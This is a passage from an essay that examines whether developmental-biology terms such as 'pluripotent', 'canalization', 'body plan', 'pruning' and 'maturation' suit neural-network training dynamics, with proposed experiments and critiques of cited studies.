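| Pluripotent | Randomly initialised | An expectation that options narrow during training | New name for now, with a testable but doubtful implication |
| Canalization | Robustness to the seed or to disturbances | Waddington's comparison of normal and mutant animals | New name until someone makes that comparison |
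| Body plan | Universality | A fixed arrangement of parts | Mostly a new name, and the added part fails for attention heads |
| Head-to-tail and back-to-belly axes | First and second principal components | Nothing measurable | New name |
| Embryology | Training dynamics | A way of plotting checkpoints | New name that brought a useful method |
| Pruning | Falling Fisher information | An expectation that connections disappear | Misleading |
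| Maturation | Plateau or convergence of the loss | An expectation of an adult form | Misleading |

### How to test whether a network is pluripotent

*Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks* (Hoogland, 2024) describes training as a path from an initial "pluripotent" state to a final "differentiated" form. In biology, a pluripotent cell can form every cell type of the body. Biologists test this by putting cells into an early mouse embryo and checking whether their descendants turn up in all its tissues. They also grow cells in a dish with signals that normally produce nerve, muscle or gut. A skin cell fails these tests even though it has the same genome as a cell that passes, so the term distinguishes cells that would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

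The word "pluripotent" presumably seemed apt for a randomly initialised network because the network has no distinct parts yet and can learn many different tasks. But potency is a property of cells, and a network is a whole system. Waddington's landscape doesn't settle whether a network is better compared to a cell or to an embryo. According to APS's *On phenotypic variation and Waddington's Landscape*, a physics conference talk, Francis Crick took the rolling ball to be a single cell, while Waddington meant the whole embryo. Waddington's version fits a training run better, because one network follows one path, but it fits the word "pluripotent" worse, because a whole embryo doesn't become nerve instead of muscle.

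An equivalent test would go as follows:

1. Save checkpoints throughout a training run, including one at step 0.
2. Choose a wide range of new tasks, and fix the score that counts as success on each.
3. Train a separate copy of every checkpoint on every task, with the same amount of data and a learning rate tuned for each copy.
4. Calculate the potency of each checkpoint:

$$P(t) = \frac{\text{number of tasks on which checkpoint } t \text{ succeeds}}{\text{number of tasks tried}}$$

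The required scores have to be absolute, because if success meant matching a network trained from random weights, the checkpoint at step 0 would pass by definition. Tuning the learning rate also matters, since a low rate can make a network look permanently damaged when a higher one would let it recover.

If the biological term fits, *P* should start high and fall as training goes on, but during general pretraining it probably rises at first. Engineers fine-tune pretrained language models because these models learn most new language tasks from far less data than a randomly initialized network needs. The pretrained network is therefore the better candidate for comparison with a stem cell.

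Nobody appears to have run this experiment as a test of pluripotency, but some studies contain parts of it. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B and found that the capacity to learn rose and then fell, though they tried only a few tasks and did not start from step 0. Warm-started image classifiers did worse than randomly initialized ones, which fits the biological meaning of pluripotency better than the OLMo-1B result does.

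Moving one attention head to a different position in another network and continuing training would be closer to a transplant. If heads moved early in training took on the function needed at their new position, and heads moved late kept their original function, "differentiated" would mean roughly what it means for a cell. Singh and colleagues moved a whole layer between checkpoints, but they kept it in the same position to see whether it still performed its original function.

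Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, comes closest to measuring a checkpoint's future. Truong trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, tripled the weight decay for 200 steps at each of 114 checkpoints, and compared the test loss at step 500 with that of an undisturbed copy. Truong ran three repeats with different batches to measure how much of the effect was chance. The reliability was 0.93 (1 would mean that repeats always agreed), so a checkpoint's response to this disturbance is reproducible.

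It was much harder to predict that response from the checkpoint itself. Truong took 15 measurements of the weights, the internal representations and the optimizer, and used them to find checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. The matches were 16.1% better than matches based only on loss and the size of the weights. But when Truong shuffled the extra information between runs as a control, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well. Finding out a checkpoint's potency may therefore require doing the additional training. The networks also learned the same task throughout, so the experiment measures sensitivity and not the range of things a network could become.

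### Canalization across seeds and within a run

Waddington introduced canalization in the 1940s. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) describes it as a possible explanation for how embryos reliably reach predictable forms despite mutations and environmental changes. According to *Canalization and control in automata networks* (2013), the evidence was that normal animals vary less in appearance than most mutants do, which suggests that normal development is buffered in some way.

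Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, use "canalization" for disturbances that lose some of their effect late in a single training run. The more obvious use of the word in neural networks is for a result that comes out the same whatever the seed. Lin and Wang studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. At thousands of points during this delay, they raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and let training continue. They trained 239,260 disturbed copies of 70 networks.

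Early disturbances changed when a network began to generalise, but not in any consistent direction. Later in training, larger increases in weight decay consistently made the network generalise sooner. Late disturbances also left the network close to an undisturbed copy, with almost no barrier of high loss between their weights. Lin and Wang compare this to a ball in a deep valley, which a push can speed up or slow down but no longer send into another valley.

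The image of canalization fits, but it came after the measurements. *The Butterfly Effect* had already reported that earlier disturbances lead to larger barriers, and Lin and Wang explain the orderly timing with a theory of weight decay, not embryology. Their "canalization" covers both low barriers and orderly timing, but the two don't always occur together. In one of their three tasks, the barriers were low well before the timing became orderly.

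Their networks were also clearly sensitive to the seed. On the main task, only 177 of 1,000 networks with the same architecture and training examples reached 95% accuracy on new examples before training ended. The team analysed 30 of the 105 that showed a long delay followed by a sharp rise. That selection is reasonable for studying the delay, but it gives little evidence of how predictable the outcome is.

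*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) shows an even clearer split between the two senses. A massive activation is an exceptionally large value in one of the channels that carry information through a language model. The channel becomes fixed early within a run, but which channel it is varies arbitrarily between runs. In a model with 51 million weights, the largest value moved from channel 221 to 308 to 207, then stayed there from about step 5,000. With another seed, it ended up in channel 263. Three seeds of Pythia-410m shared none of their top three channels.

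Networks can become less alike while they all improve. Suppose the right probability for some token is 0.5. Two models that both give it 0.1 agree. If they later give it 0.4 and 0.6, both are closer to the right value but further from each other. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports a phase like this, in which language models start to use context and their predictions diverge sharply. The timing of a change can be much more consistent, as it was for previous-token heads in the Pythia models. In the smallest of these models, Trott found the same timing regardless of which story the test text came from.

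"Robust to the seed" is clearer than "canalized," which means little unless the writer specifies a trait and a type of disturbance. The word also has another meaning in *Continual Developmental Neurosimulation Using Embodied Computational Agents* (2021), where a "canalization function" is a switch that moves development onto a new path.

Biology does suggest one experiment that an ordinary study of seeds would not include. A researcher could train a standard architecture and many arbitrarily altered versions of it, using many seeds for each, and check whether the standard one varies least across seeds. If it did, and the altered versions were not simply worse at the task, years of selection by engineers might have given the standard architecture something like Waddington's buffer.

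### Embryology under its older names

Interpretability researchers already had the word "universality" for the hypothesis that different networks learn the same structures. Wang and colleagues did test that hypothesis, since the rainbow serpent could have failed to appear in the other three seeds. The term "body plan" also implies a fixed layout, which the heads don't have.

The study of checkpoints also had a name already, training dynamics. Saphra (2021), in *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, argued that explaining why these models work requires analysing how they train. Saphra took inspiration from developmental linguistics, which studies how children acquire language. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, makes a similar case and uses the same name. The term "embryology" therefore wasn't needed to make checkpoints seem worth studying, although it may have persuaded people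 whom the plainer name did not.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues have moved partly back towards technical language. They first released their study of stages in small transformers as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), and presented some of their results as evidence for a landscape "in the sense of Waddington". They later retitled it to refer to the degeneracy of the loss landscape, which they had measured.

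### Pruning and maturation

Pruning in a young brain removes connections, and in machine learning the word already means deleting weights from a network, usually to make it smaller. Some researchers interpret Fisher information as a measure of how important the weights are. Calling a fall in Fisher information "pruning" would give the word a third meaning that conflicts with the other two.

The classifier with one weight, whose Fisher information falls as it becomes confident, shows the conflict:

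| Weight | Probability of "yes" | Fisher information | Probability after deleting the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

As the weight grows from 0 to 4, its Fisher information falls by more than 90%. Deleting the weight would change nothing when it is 0 but would ruin the classifier when it is 4. Calling this fall in Fisher information "pruning" wrongly suggests that the weight is being removed, when the classifier has come to depend on it.

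"Maturation" has a similar problem when it refers to a loss that has levelled off. One network in the grokking study classified all its training examples correctly by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% accuracy on new ones until about epoch 9,600. Calling it mature based on its training results would have been wrong for more than 9,000 epochs. "The loss has levelled off" is hardly longer than "the network has matured", and it doesn't rule out that other things may still be changing.

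### What the borrowed words brought with them

A defender of these terms can fairly object that the four questions are too strict, because they cover the predictions a word leads to but not the methods that come with it. In a passage from the notes *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the AI researcher Philip Agre observed that a new technical method often arrives with a new way of talking. People who try to use such a method alongside existing ones can distort it back into something traditional, and new words might prevent that. Someone who dismisses every new vocabulary as relabelling will sometimes dismiss a new method too.

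The spacing fin is the best example. Wang and colleagues found it by using UMAP at several checkpoints, much as biologists use UMAP to follow gene activity in embryos. The map changed shape as the induction circuit formed, so they looked for other large changes in shape. The most obvious was the group of spacing tokens that became the fin.

The method comes only partly from embryology. Researchers had already used UMAP on language models in 2019 to show that different senses of the word "die" form separate clusters. Susceptibilities come from physics, and Wang and colleagues point out that physicists and biologists both find structure by applying many disturbances and looking for parts that respond together. Embryology did contribute the idea of redrawing the map over time and treating a change of shape as a clue, and that idea would be just as useful if the serpent were called a "UMAP of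 susceptibilities".

### What readers may wrongly infer

McDermott's test is also useful for the fin. Wang and colleagues describe it as "dedicated to counting space tokens", and the word "fin" also suggests a purpose. If we rename it "cluster 7", we can still say that the attention heads respond differently after a long run of spaces, but this doesn't show that the model counts the spaces or uses the count. Similarly, when the paper describes tokens that "migrated" along the body, the heads' responses to those tokens have changed, but nothing has travelled through the network.

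"Differentiated" and "canalized" can make a change sound permanent. An engineer who believed a circuit had differentiated might stop checking it and miss a later loss, such as when networks lost in-context learning late in training. Even in biology, differentiation can be reversed. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned mouse skin cells back into pluripotent cells by adding four genes. Engineers can reverse changes in a network more easily, by reloading an earlier checkpoint.

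The word "embryo" also implies that an adult form will follow. Mitchell recounts that in 1958 the New York Times called the perceptron, an early neural network built by Frank Rosenblatt, "the embryo of an electronic computer" that the US Navy expected to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Eleven years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only a very limited range of problems. More training would not have turned Rosenblatt's machine into the one the newspaper described, so engineers had to design different networks.
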